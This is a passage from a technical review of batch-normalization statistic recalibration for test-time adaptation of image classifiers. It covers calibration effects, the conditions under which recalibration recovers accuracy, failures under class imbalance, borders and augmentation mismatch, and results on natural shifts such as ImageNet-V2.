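Most of the improvement in ECE on CIFAR-10-C probably came from better accuracy. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Under that assumption, average confidence was about 72.3 + 21.5 = 93.8% before recomputation and 83.6 + 11.3 = 94.9% afterward, so it rose by only about 1 point while accuracy rose by about 11. On ImageNet-C, Nado and colleagues found that confidence fell slightly and that predictions made with the same confidence were more often correct.

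Nado and colleagues compared prediction-time BN with temperature scaling, a standard remedy that divides a network's output scores by a constant tuned on clean labeled images. Calibration under corruption was worse with temperature scaling and source statistics than with prediction-time BN. They also tested an ensemble that averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. For this ensemble on ImageNet-C, prediction-time BN gave the best accuracy and the best Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, but it made the ECE worse. They suspect that their choice of bins caused this, because the Brier score doesn't use bins.

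Methods that then train the network on its own predictions can lose this benefit. Tent, for example, trains the network to make more confident predictions, whether or not they are correct. When Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran Tent on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, calibration error tripled between the start and end of adaptation (*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*).

### Batches that mix corruptions

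All the gains above come from batches that each contain one corruption type at one severity. As a control, Schneider and colleagues shuffled ImageNet-C's corruption types and severities together. Recalibration then lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%, compared with a drop from 60.8% to 49.3% on the unshuffled data.

The one-channel example from the first section, where a corruption turned each activation x into 0.5x + 2, shows the problem with mixing clean and corrupted images in a batch. If half the images are clean and half have this corruption, the channel's mean is 1 and its variance is 1.625. After normalization, clean activations become 0.78x − 0.78 and corrupted ones become 0.39x + 0.78. The corrupted images have a smaller offset than the 2 they had under source statistics, but their spread has shrunk further. The clean images, which the source statistics handled correctly,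 now have an offset too.

Nado and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion. They mixed 5 or 19 kinds of shift in batches of 500 images, and prediction-time BN still outperformed the source statistics, although mixing reduced its advantage. Their main measure in this test was calibration, while Schneider and colleagues measured error. Calibration can improve even when accuracy falls, as it did when Nado and colleagues applied prediction-time BN to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-v2, a newly collected set of natural photographs. Both results are therefore plausible, because mixing can remove nearly all of the accuracy gain and still leave some improvement in calibration.

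Later evidence also favors keeping corruptions in separate batches. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* found that the same model scored clearly higher when each evaluation batch held a single domain than when batches mixed several. A system that receives images from many cameras would do better to compute separate statistics for each camera, if it knows which camera took each image.

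### Corrupted advertising data

Nado and colleagues also tested prediction-time BN outside image recognition, using data from the company Criteo to predict whether a user will click on an advertisement. Their network turns each categorical feature into a vector, joins the vectors, and passes the result through one BN layer and three fully connected layers. To simulate a shift, they replaced features with random values, with probabilities from 5% to 95%.

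Predictions worsened as the probability rose, under both source and target statistics. With batches of 500, prediction-time BN slowed this decline, as measured by both the Brier score and the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a clicked advertisement above an unclicked one. It could not prevent the decline, since a randomized feature no longer carries information about the click. The result shows that the benefit isn't confined to convolutional networks, but it comes from one dataset and one artificial kind of corruption.

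### Its place as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Recalibration is now a standard baseline for test-time adaptation, and many newer methods include it as a component. On BN networks it still accounts for much of their gain. Mehrbod and colleagues compared several methods on a ResNet-50, using all 19 corruption types of ImageNet-C at severity 3:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 41.6% |
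| Recalibration | 53.1% |
| Tent | 53.1% |
| SAR, a more stable relative of Tent | 53.2% |
| Quantile recalibration | 54.4% |

Quantile recalibration, the paper's own method, matches 100 intervals of each channel's distribution instead of only its mean and variance. Plain recalibration achieved 90% of the gain from quantile recalibration.

In the August 2026 study of CIFAR-10-C, training with Tent gained 13.29 points on average, compared with 12.17 for recalibration. Tent was ahead at all five severities, but the study doesn't treat this ranking as established because the confidence intervals overlap. EATA, which trains only on confident and varied predictions, gained 12.25 points and behaved almost exactly like plain recalibration.

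*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested recalibration as part of a larger method, in which one copy of the network, the teacher, supplies the labels for training another copy. Performance was better overall when the teacher updated its BN statistics than when it kept its source statistics.

The main objection to the baseline is that it needs a suitable batch. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, calls reliance on batch size at test time unrealistic. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) tests its method on ImageNet-C with batches of 2, 4 and 16 images, and attributes instability in small batches to BN. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) adapts to one image at a time, including in streams where each class arrives in one long run. Even a large batch from such a stream contains mostly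 one class, so its statistics reflect that class more than the corruption.

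## Why does correcting only means and variances work?

Recalibration changes two numbers per channel and no weights, yet it recovers accuracy after corruptions as different as noise, fog and JPEG compression. The most precise explanation is that many corruptions rescale and shift a channel's activations by roughly the same amounts in every image, and recomputing the mean and variance cancels this kind of change. Two other explanations are that the statistics encode information about the domain and that they keep activations in the range the later layers were trained on. Both are compatible with the first, but they are less useful for predicting when recalibration should fail.

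### Do the statistics store knowledge of the domain?

Li and colleagues proposed that a network's weights store information about the labels, while its BN statistics store information about the domain, the kind of data the network was trained on. If so, replacing the statistics would adapt the network to a new domain without losing the information about the labels.

Li and colleagues based this on a pilot experiment with a BN network trained on ImageNet. They took images of the same classes from two collections, the Caltech-256 dataset and Bing image search, and ran them through the network in batches of 64, each from a single collection. For each batch, they joined the means and variances of all the features in one layer into a vector. A linear classifier could identify the batch's collection almost perfectly from this vector. The two collections formed separate clusters in both shallow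 and deep layers, so Li and colleagues concluded that adapting the output layer alone would not be enough.

They also measured how much source and target activations differed before and after AdaBN, using product photos from Amazon as the source and photos from a webcam or a digital SLR camera as the target. They treated each feature's activations as a bell curve and computed a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two curves are identical:

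| Transfer | Layer | Divergence before | Divergence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon to webcam | shallow | 0.0716 | 0.0227 |
| Amazon to webcam | deep | 0.0614 | 0.0134 |
| Amazon to SLR | shallow | 0.2307 | 0.0266 |
| Amazon to SLR | deep | 0.0502 | 0.0140 |

Neither result establishes the hypothesis. Statistics that reveal the domain can also carry information about labels, since a channel's mean shifts when class frequencies change. The pilot could not detect this because both collections contained the same classes. Clearly different statistics also don't guarantee a benefit. On the same two collections, AdaBN raised accuracy from 64.6% to 68.1% for a network trained on Bing images and tested on Caltech-256, but only from 35.1% to 35.2% in the other direction.

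The fall in divergence is even weaker evidence. The divergence between two bell curves depends only on their means and variances, which AdaBN resets, so it could fall just as far if the recalibrated network confused every class.

Benz and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in one randomly chosen layer of a ResNet-50. Two batches of different clean images had very similar statistics, and so did two batches of different noisy images. A clean batch and a noisy batch differed more, even when they contained the same images. The noise therefore affected the statistics more than the choice of images did. But large random batches tend to have similar mixes of classes, so this comparison also can't rule out that the statistics contain label information.

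The division between weights and statistics isn't clean in the mathematics. If a weight w and a bias c follow a BN layer, and we leave out γ and β, then:

w · (x − μ)/σ + c = (w/σ) · x + (c − wμ/σ)

Replacing the statistics therefore has the same effect as a restricted change to the weights and biases. Li and colleagues used this kind of formula to answer a different doubt, that scaling and shifting are too simple to undo a complicated change. A nonlinear function follows each layer, so a sequence of simple corrections can amount to a complicated one.

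### Do activations leave the range seen in training?

Nado and colleagues start from the later layers, which learned to process activations within a certain range. They plotted the activations of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C. With source statistics, the activations on corrupted images moved outside the training range. Prediction-time BN brought them back and made their distribution closer in shape to the training distribution. In the last hidden layer, corruptions that moved the activations further tended to give worse Brier scores.

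Returning activations to the familiar range isn't enough for good predictions. Nado and colleagues note that a method could move unfamiliar activations to places where the network is confidently wrong. In their experiments, prediction-time BN instead seemed to move them to where the network was uncertain.

Nado and colleagues measured how far activations spread in different directions, using the eigenvalues of the covariance matrices for the last hidden layer and the output scores. Prediction-time BN brought these eigenvalues closer to their training values but didn't match them. The researchers suggest that the remaining difference could explain why the network is still less confident on corrupted images than on training images.

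BN scales and shifts each channel separately, so recalibrating a layer cannot change the correlation between two of its channels. Suppose two channels each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0 on the source data and 0.8 on the target data. Their covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 1 and 1 on the source and 1.8 and 0.2 on the target, and recalibrating this layer leaves the target eigenvalues at 1.8 and 0.2. Corrections in earlier layers can still change the correlation indirectly. Li and colleagues considered correcting correlations too, but this requires inverting a covariance matrix, which is impossible when a batch contains fewer images than the layer has features.

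### The exact condition for recovery

Burns and Steinhardt state when recalibration works perfectly. The shift must turn every activation x in a channel into

x̃ = a·x + b

with the same a and b for every example and every position. Different channels may have different values. If the clean activations have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the shifted ones have mean aμ + b and, for positive a, standard deviation aσ. Standardizing them gives:

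(ax + b − aμ − b) / (aσ) = (x − μ)/σ

This is the value the layer would have produced on the clean image, as in the one-channel example of the first section.

Real shifts only approximate this form. Burns and Steinhardt therefore add an error term e to each activation, with mean zero and a size of at most r. If we take a clean mean of zero and an error uncorrelated with x, their bound on the difference between the recovered activation x′ and the clean one is:

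|x′ − x| ≤ 2|x|δ + (r/a)(1 + 2δ), where δ = r/(aσ) is below 1

For σ = 1, r = 0.05 and x = 1, the bound is 0.32 if the shift halves the activations (a = 0.5) and 2.0 if it shrinks them to a tenth (a = 0.1). Recalibration scales up the error along with the activations, so it can recover little from a channel whose signal has almost disappeared.

### Why blur, noise and color changes come close

Burns and Steinhardt treat each filter as a detector for some pattern, and consider what happens when that pattern becomes more common or fainter in all images. If green is evidence for a frog and every image becomes greener, "somewhat green" no longer indicates a frog, though "very green" still does. Subtracting the new mean corrects for this by measuring greenness relative to the new average. If blur weakens all edges, an edge detector's activations move toward zero and their variance falls. Dividing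 by the new, smaller standard deviation amplifies what remains of the signal.

We can check some of this directly for the first layer. Adding the same amount to every pixel adds a constant to a filter's output, so a = 1 and b is the same everywhere, except at image borders and clipped pixels. A uniform blur multiplies each level of detail by a fixed factor, so the output of a filter that responds to a narrow range of detail shrinks by about the same factor everywhere.

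Random noise doesn't have the form ax + b at this stage, but a rectifier sets its negative half to zero. Where there is no other signal, this leaves a positive average of about 0.4 times the noise's standard deviation. A later filter that combines many positions then receives a roughly constant offset, which recalibration can subtract.

The condition also predicts that the mean and the variance should both need correcting. For a channel with a clean mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, correcting only the mean gives ax, and correcting only the variance gives x + b/a. If a is below 1, the second result has a larger offset than before. Benz and colleagues tested each correction separately, with these accuracies:

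| Network and benchmark | Source statistics | New means only | New variances only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-C | 32.9% | 29.0% | 23.4% | 41.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | 39.2% | 37.2% | 34.2% | 48.7% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10-C | 68.2% | 69.3% | 79.3% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10-C | 70.7% | 71.7% | 81.6% | 81.4% |

The ImageNet-C results fit the prediction, since correcting only the means or only the variances was worse than correcting neither. The ResNet-20 result doesn't fit, because adding the new means to the new variances made it 6.3 points worse. If the condition held exactly and the estimates were accurate, adding the means could not make the result worse. These means probably reflected something other than the corruption, perhaps the particular 32 images used to estimate them.

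Much of the damage is not a shared scaling and shift. Benz and colleagues found a gap of about 25 points between the recalibrated ResNet-20 and a network trained on Gaussian noise, and the gap was just as large for shot noise, impulse noise and frosted-glass blur.

### Recalibration as style transfer

Neural style transfer repaints one image, such as a photograph, with the colors and textures of another, such as a painting. The original method compares correlations between channels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, showed that this amounts to matching the distributions of the two images' features, with each position in an image counted as one sample. They then tried a simpler measure of the difference in style, which uses only the mean and standard deviation of each of the C channels in a layer:

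style difference = (1/C) Σ [(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²]

Changing an image to bring its channel means and standard deviations closer to those of a style image, while preserving its content, also transferred the style. So in image networks, these statistics capture much of what people perceive as color and texture.

Burns and Steinhardt interpret AdaBN as style transfer from the target data back to the source data. They predict that it will help with changes in style and local image detail, but not with more abstract changes. AdaBN improved accuracy on ImageNet-C and raised it from 7.1% to 10.2% on Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the textures of ImageNet photographs. It slightly lowered accuracy on newly collected photographs.

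They emphasize the relative gain on Stylized ImageNet, which is 43%, compared with 23% on ImageNet-C. But the absolute gain on Stylized ImageNet was only 3.1 points, and the network still misclassified about 90% of the images. This is a poor result for a method that supposedly reverses changes in style. The affine condition offers an explanation, because Stylized ImageNet alters its images in so many different ways that no single a and b can describe the change.

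Another part of their argument relies on earlier work that concluded ImageNet networks depend too heavily on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They suppressed shape, texture and color separately and found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. This finding weakens the claim that hidden layers mostly represent style. It weakens the prediction about local detail less, because noise and blur also alter the small edges and corners that make up local shape.

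### Distance between statistics and error

If mismatched statistics cause errors, a larger mismatch should mean more errors. Schneider and colleagues computed a ResNet-50's target statistics for each of the 95 versions of ImageNet-C and measured their distance from the source statistics. They used a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become another. For a single channel, the normalized version is:

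W² = (μ_t − μ_s)²/σ_s² + (σ_t/σ_s − 1)²

The subscripts s and t stand for source and target. The calculation ignores correlations between channels. The distance, averaged over layers, correlated with the unadapted network's error, almost linearly within each corruption category.

They then fitted a line to the five severities of one extra corruption per category and used it to predict the error on the other corruptions in that category. The predictions were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points for noise, 7.0 for digital corruptions, 11.0 for blur and 11.2 for weather. The distance can therefore give a rough estimate of how badly a network will do on new unlabeled data.

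The correlation doesn't prove that the mismatch causes the errors. The distance still correlated with error after recalibration corrected the statistics, so it must partly reflect how badly the corruption damaged the images.

Another of their experiments is better evidence of a causal effect. They installed the statistics of corrupted images in the network and then tested it on clean images, so that only the statistics were wrong. Average error rates were as follows:

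| Category | Corrupted images, source statistics | Corrupted images, target statistics | Clean images, target statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 73.3% | 58.4% | 93.6% |
| Blur | 64.9% | 55.7% | 57.1% |
| Digital | 54.4% | 41.5% | 46.2% |
| Weather | 53.9% | 43.8% | 43.7% |

Wrong statistics can ruin a network's predictions even when the images and weights are unchanged. With its source statistics, the network's error on clean images is about 24%.

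Correcting means and variances recovers less than a third of the accuracy lost on ImageNet-C, so Schneider and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they conclude that differences in these statistics can mostly explain the loss on corrupted images. They argue more convincingly that the gain shows some useful features survive, since no change of statistics could help if corruption had destroyed all the features a network uses.

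### Matching the whole but not the classes

The main objection to all explanations based on matching distributions is that the overall distribution of a feature z is a mixture of one distribution per class:

p(z) = Σ p(y) · p(z | y)

Two domains can have the same p(z) while their classes occupy different parts of it. Zhao et al. (2019) give an example with one feature in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Source values are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with class 1 in the upper half. Target values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with class 1 in the lower half. Subtracting each domain's mean, as recalibration would, makes the two distributions identical but puts class 1 at opposite ends. After this alignment, any classifier that is always right on the source is always wrong on the target, although a simple rule could have classified both domains perfectly before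 it.

This example has the form ax + b, with a = −1 and b = 1. Burns and Steinhardt's theorem excludes it by requiring a to be positive. But a = 1 and b = 2 would give the same target values, so unlabeled data can't show which of the two shifts took place. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) makes the more general point that, with one source domain and no target labels, there is no way to verify that the classes line up. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) adds that making domains look alike can introduce an error that can't be detected without labels.

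A standard theorem on domain adaptation bounds target error by the sum of the source error, a distance between the domains, and the combined error of the best single classifier for both. Alignment reduces the distance, but the last term depends on the unknown target labels, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that alignment lowers target error. In Zhao and colleagues' example, alignment raises the combined error from 0 to 1.

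The objection is weaker for synthetic corruptions. Each corrupted image comes from a clean image with the same label, and if the shift is shared and a is positive, recalibration restores every activation individually, and therefore every class. Benz and colleagues compared the features of each clean image with those of a copy with added Gaussian noise. Recalibration made the two sets of features more similar at all five severities, so it did more than match overall distributions.

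That protection can fail if the classes also change in frequency. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) analyzes four classes with bell-shaped distributions. If the classes have source means μ_i that average to zero and target frequencies π_j, and the corruption moves them all by Δ, the target mean is Δ + Σ π_j μ_j. Subtracting it removes Δ but leaves class i at μ_i − Σ π_j μ_j, so every class is displaced from its source mean unless the sum is zero.

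## When does recomputation make predictions worse?

Recalibration restores a network's activations when a shift scales and offsets them by the same amounts in every image and at every position. Burns and Steinhardt describe three kinds of shift that break this condition and make the recalibrated network less accurate than the unadapted one. Class frequencies may change, only part of each image may change, or some kinds of example within a class may become more common. The last two can happen while class frequencies stay fixed and every input keeps its correct label, so the covariate-shift assumption doesn't rule them out.

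### When the classes change in frequency

Burns and Steinhardt start with a single feature x and two equally common classes. Within each class, x has a normal distribution with variance 1, centered at −2 for class −1 and at +2 for class +1. The overall mean is 0, and a classifier that predicts the sign of x is wrong 2.3% of the time.

Now suppose that class −1 rises from 1/2 to 7/8 of the examples. The distribution within each class is unchanged, so the error without recomputation stays at 2.3%. But the mean falls to −2 × 7/8 + 2 × 1/8 = −1.5, and recomputation restores it to 0 by adding 1.5 to every value. This moves class −1 from −2 to −0.5 and class +1 from 2 to 3.5. The classifier then gets 30.9% of class −1 wrong and almost none of class +1, for a total error of about 27%. Correcting the variance too would stretch the values around 0 without changing their signs, so the error would stay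 the same.

In terms of the original x, recalibration has moved the decision boundary from 0 to −1.5. The best boundary for the new class frequencies is about +0.49, since a borderline example is now more likely to belong to class −1. Recalibration therefore moves the boundary in the wrong direction.

To test this on images, Burns and Steinhardt applied AdaBN to subsets of the CIFAR-10-C classes, while still letting the network predict any of the ten. Accuracy fell as they removed classes, from 83.6% with all ten to below 50% with only one. In *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues ran a similar test on clean and corrupted images, using batches of 500 images from a single class. Recalibration lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 19.9% on clean images and from 59.2% to 17.0% at the highest corruption severity, so after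 recalibration the class mix affected accuracy far more than the corruption did.

Recomputation reduces accuracy most on the class that dominates the batch. When Vianna and colleagues computed the statistics from one class and tested the network on all ten, accuracy fell sharply on that class, while other classes lost less or gained slightly. They attribute this to the last layers of a well-trained network, which gather each class into a tight cluster that lies in a direction nearly perpendicular to the others. The mean of a one-class batch is the center of that class's cluster, so subtracting it removes the signal that identifies the class and barely affects the others. Both teams traced most of the accuracy loss to the deep layers, and not recomputing the statistics in those layers reduces it.

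Most real batches contain more than one class. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* measures accuracy when the classes are mixed but imbalanced, using images at the highest corruption severity. In one test on CIFAR-10-C, class frequencies decline gradually from the most common to the rarest. Recomputing the statistics raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.0% when the largest class made up 24% of the images, but lowered it from 71.4% to 67.0% when that share was 40%.

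In another test, a single class dominates each stretch of the data and the remaining classes are equally rare. The table gives the accuracy after recalibration, with shares calculated from the paper's imbalance ratios:

| Share of the dominant class | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes equal | 85.3% | 59.8% | 31.5% |
| 50% | | | 19.8% |
| 67–69% | 50.0% | 29.1% | |
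| 83–85% | 34.6% | 18.8% | 8.4% |
| Over 99% | 20.3% | 9.3% | 3.4% |
| *Source statistics, for comparison* | 71.7% | 41.5% | 18.0% |

On ImageNet-C, recomputing the statistics still helped slightly when half the images belonged to one class. When one class made up two-thirds or more of the images, it made predictions worse on all three benchmarks. Accuracy with the source statistics stayed nearly the same regardless of the class mix.

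The network also tends to confuse the common class with classes that resemble it, such as airplanes with ships or cats with dogs, and these mistakes are similar across different corruptions. In a stream of mostly cat pictures, the network would therefore label many cats as dogs.

### When only part of the image changes

BN computes one mean and one variance over all positions in a channel. Burns and Steinhardt model this with two positions, x₁ and x₂, both with a variance of 1 within each class. The value x₁ has a mean of 2 for class −1 and 6 for class +1, while x₂ has a mean of 4 for both and carries no information about the class. The classifier predicts +1 when x₁ is above 4 and is wrong 2.3% of the time.

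The shift sets x₂ to 0 in every example. This doesn't affect the classifier, which ignores x₂, but the pooled mean falls from 4 to 2. With σ_s and σ_t for the source and target standard deviations, matching the old statistics gives:

x₁′ = (σ_s/σ_t) · (x₁ − 2) + 4

The center of class −1 is at x₁ = 2, so it lands on the decision boundary at 4 and the classifier misclassifies half of that class. Class +1 stays well above the boundary, so the total error is about 25%.

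The result for class −1 is the same for any σ_s and σ_t. Burns and Steinhardt use variances of 1 for the source and 0.5 for the target, which are averages of the spread within each class and position. The variance that BN would compute also includes the distances between the centers, and rises from 3 in the source to 6.5 in the target. The center of class +1 is at 9.7 with their variances and at 6.7 with the ones BN would compute.

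In an experiment on images, a black border a quarter of the image wide covered each side, leaving only the central 25% of the area visible. The border alone lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 65.0%, and AdaBN lowered it further to 52.5%. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, AdaBN lowered accuracy on bordered images from 22.6% to 11.8%. Activation maps from the first and twenty-first BN layers showed that accuracy fell because AdaBN rescaled the whole map to compensate for the border, which moved the activations in the center further from normal.

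The size of this effect follows from formulas in Yu, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Region Normalization for Image Inpainting*, a paper on networks that fill in missing parts of images. If a share u of the positions keeps its mean μ and variance σ², and all other positions take the value c, then:

pooled mean = uμ + (1 − u)c

pooled variance = uσ² + u(1 − u)(μ − c)²

Suppose a channel's central activations have mean 0 and variance 1, as they did on the source data. If the border covers 75% of the positions and gives a constant activation of −2, the pooled mean is −1.5 and the pooled variance is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. Recalibration then adds 1.5 to every activation in the center, which the source statistics would have left unchanged. If the central activations are normally distributed, a rectifier now sets about 7% of them to zero instead of half.

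Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by training a network that normalizes the missing and intact regions separately. A user who knows where a border lies could similarly leave out the border's positions when recomputing the statistics. This becomes harder in deeper layers, because each convolution mixes values from both sides of the edge. For the same reason, Yu and colleagues train later layers to detect the regions instead of relying on the original mask.

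### When some kinds of example become more common

A change in the proportions of distinct subgroups within a class has much the same effect as a change in class frequencies. In Burns and Steinhardt's example, half of class −1 is centered at −9 and half at −1, each with a variance of 1. The classifier predicts the sign of x. It correctly classifies almost all of the subgroup at −9 but misclassifies 15.9% of the subgroup at −1, so the error for the class is 7.9%.

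If the subgroup at −9 grows to 3/4 of the class, the error falls to 4.0%, because easy examples have become more common. Meanwhile, the mean of the class moves from −5 to −7 and its variance falls from 17 to 13. To keep the example simple, Burns and Steinhardt normalize this class by itself. Restoring its old mean and variance gives:

x′ = √(17/13) · (x + 7) − 5

The center of the smaller subgroup moves from −1 to +1.9, which is on the wrong side of the boundary. The classifier then misclassifies 95% of that subgroup, and the error for the whole class rises to about 24%.

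Data augmentation creates such subgroups in practice. For CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, Burns and Steinhardt trained on randomly shifted crops, many of which had a strip of black padding along an edge. The test images have no padding. In one channel of the first BN layer, a padded training image produced a peak of high activations that disappeared without the padding. This lowered the channel's mean, and AdaBN raised all the remaining activations to compensate, although they needed no correction.

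As a result, AdaBN lowered accuracy even on clean test images. The remedy is to estimate the statistics on augmented target images, as in the earlier tests on corrupted images:

| Dataset | Source statistics | AdaBN | AdaBN with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 92.8% | 94.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 63.8% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3% | 83.6% | 86.7% |
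| TinyImageNet-C | 24.7% | 40.1% | 41.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1% | 46.9% | 43.3% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% |

Wu and Johnson found a similar small drop in accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs. Their network's error rose from 23.4% to 23.8% when they estimated the statistics on the unaugmented validation images, even though they tested on those same images. They suspect the cause is an inconsistency between the augmented images used to train the weights and the unaugmented ones used to estimate the statistics.

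Augmentation recovered nearly all of the loss on clean images, but it made results on ImageNet-C 3.6 points worse. This may be because ImageNet augmentation usually enlarges a random part of the image, which smooths noise and magnifies blur. The statistics would then reflect a different corruption from the one in the test images. Augmenting the target images is therefore a sensible default only when it doesn't change the corruption.

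Batches that mix several corruptions also break the condition. In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider such mixtures, small batches and uneven class frequencies quite common in practice. They identify biased BN statistics as a key obstacle to stable adaptation in all three situations.

Statistics computed on corrupted images make predictions on clean images worse. In Wu and Johnson's test, using statistics from low-contrast images raised the error on ordinary images from 23.4% to 39.7%. A camera system that recalibrates in fog and then freezes its statistics could therefore do badly when the fog lifts.

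### Can a user without labels detect the problem?

Burns and Steinhardt warn that it may be hard to tell in practice whether a shift breaks the condition. The augmentation mismatch is the easiest problem to detect, because the user can check for it before deployment by recomputing the statistics on held-out, labeled source images. Accuracy should stay almost the same. If it drops, the cause is how the statistics were estimated, since these images have not shifted.

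A border is often visible in the images. Users might detect subtler cases by computing the channel means separately for each position. A shared shift should change the means by similar amounts across the image, whereas a border changes them much more at the edges. Neither Burns and Steinhardt nor Yu and colleagues test this check, and it wouldn't show whether recalibration had lowered accuracy.

Averaging the predicted probabilities over a batch can reveal a change in class frequencies, but *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* shows that this check can fail when the imbalance is most severe. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, the recalibrated network's average prediction moved away from uniform as one class grew to 69% of the data, but moved back toward uniform at more extreme imbalances. At that point, the predictions for individual images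 were so uncertain that their average resembled that of a balanced batch.

The paper therefore adds a measure of confidence called prediction deviation. For K classes with predicted probabilities p₁ to p_K, it averages this quantity over the batch:

D = −(1/K) Σ log p_k

With ten classes, the prediction deviation D is 2.30 for a completely uncertain prediction and 4.15 for one that gives 91% to one class and 1% to each of the others. Both D and accuracy fell steadily as the class imbalance grew. But severe corruption can also reduce confidence, so a low D alone doesn't prove that the class frequencies have changed.

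The paper's method, DART, first trains a small extra network on labeled source batches with many class mixes, then uses both measures to correct the predictions. On CIFAR-10-C with a largest class of 40%, it raised the recalibrated network's accuracy from 67.0% to 85.1%. On ImageNet-C with a dominant class of 83%, it raised accuracy only from 8.4% to 11.5%, while keeping the source statistics gave 18.0%.

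Other methods estimate the error rate directly. Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), in *AETTA*, repeat each prediction several times with dropout and measure how often the predicted class changes. They then multiply this disagreement by a penalty for one-sided predictions:

estimated error = (E/E_max)⁻³ × disagreement

Here E is the entropy of the batch's average prediction, and E_max is its maximum, reached when all classes are equally represented. Across six adaptation methods, the estimates were off by an average of 5.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C and 9.6 on ImageNet-C.

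The penalty raises the estimated error when predictions are concentrated in a few classes, even if the data really are concentrated that way and the predictions are correct. Suppose a ten-class network correctly and confidently classifies a batch that contains only two classes, in equal numbers. E/E_max is then about 0.30 and the penalty about 37, so a disagreement of 2% gives an estimated error of 73%.

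*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm with a limit on false alarms, set at 20% in the experiments. The alarm uses how often the network is uncertain to compute a lower bound on the average error so far, and it sounds when this bound exceeds the error on source data by a chosen margin, such as 5 percentage points. With severe Gaussian noise on ImageNet, it sounded within 25 batches for every adaptation method tested. All of these methods also train the network, so the experiment doesn't show how well the alarm would work for recalibration alone.

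The guarantee requires that uncertain but correct predictions don't become too much more common than on the source data, and only labeled target data can confirm this. The alarm also compares the adapted network's performance with performance on source data, so it doesn't show whether recalibration or the shift itself caused the errors. A user could also monitor the unadapted network on the same images, but the comparison matters under severe noise, where that network failed the requirement throughout Schirmer and colleagues' experiments, so its error estimate would be unreliable.

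## How much does it help on natural shifts?

A natural shift is a difference between collections of real images, rather than an alteration researchers make with an algorithm. On these shifts, recalibration has lowered accuracy by as much as 5.2 points and raised one segmentation score by 25.6. It helped most where a different sensor had changed every image in much the same way, and had little effect or did harm where the images showed different scenes, viewpoints or selections of objects.

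### New photographs of the same classes

ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 new photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's original process as closely as possible. The photographs have no added filter or corruption, yet the accuracy of torchvision's ResNet-50 falls from 76% on the original validation images to 63% on the new ones.

Recalibration doesn't recover this loss. Prediction-time BN lowered the accuracy of Nado and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 62.0% to 58.3%, and that of their ten-network ensemble from 65.5% to 62.1%. In Burns and Steinhardt's test, AdaBN lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 60.9%. (One sentence in their paper gives 63.2% as AdaBN's accuracy, but their table lists it as the original model's.) Schneider and colleagues tried a range of batch sizes, and none improved on the source statistics.

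Batch size and augmentation explain much of the spread. Small batches give noisy statistics, and in Schneider and colleagues' tests accuracy rose toward the source level as the batches grew. Nado and colleagues used batches of 100 for their main ImageNet-C results and probably did so here, whereas Burns and Steinhardt used the whole target set. Most of the loss in Burns and Steinhardt's test seems to come from the augmentation mismatch described in the previous section, because estimating the statistics on augmented images raised accuracy to 63.8%. That is 0.6 points above the accuracy with the source statistics, but an accuracy near 63% on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the gain may be due to chance. It is unclear why accuracy in Schneider and colleagues' tests approached the source level instead of stopping two points below it, since they didn't augment their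 images either. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), which introduced a benchmark of ten adaptation methods, argues that inconsistent settings across studies make such methods hard to assess.

Nado and colleagues point out that prediction-time BN reduced the single network's calibration error on ImageNet-V2 from 8.5 to 6.5 percentage points. If the network was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell from about 70.5% to 64.8%, a larger drop than in its accuracy. The Brier score, which also reflects accuracy, worsened. For the ensemble, both measures worsened. These results are weak support for using recalibration to improve confidence estimates on ordinary photographs.

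Both teams conclude that the training statistics still describe the new photographs well. If so, the 13-point drop has some other cause, and recalibration can only add estimation error.

### Photographs that classifiers find hard

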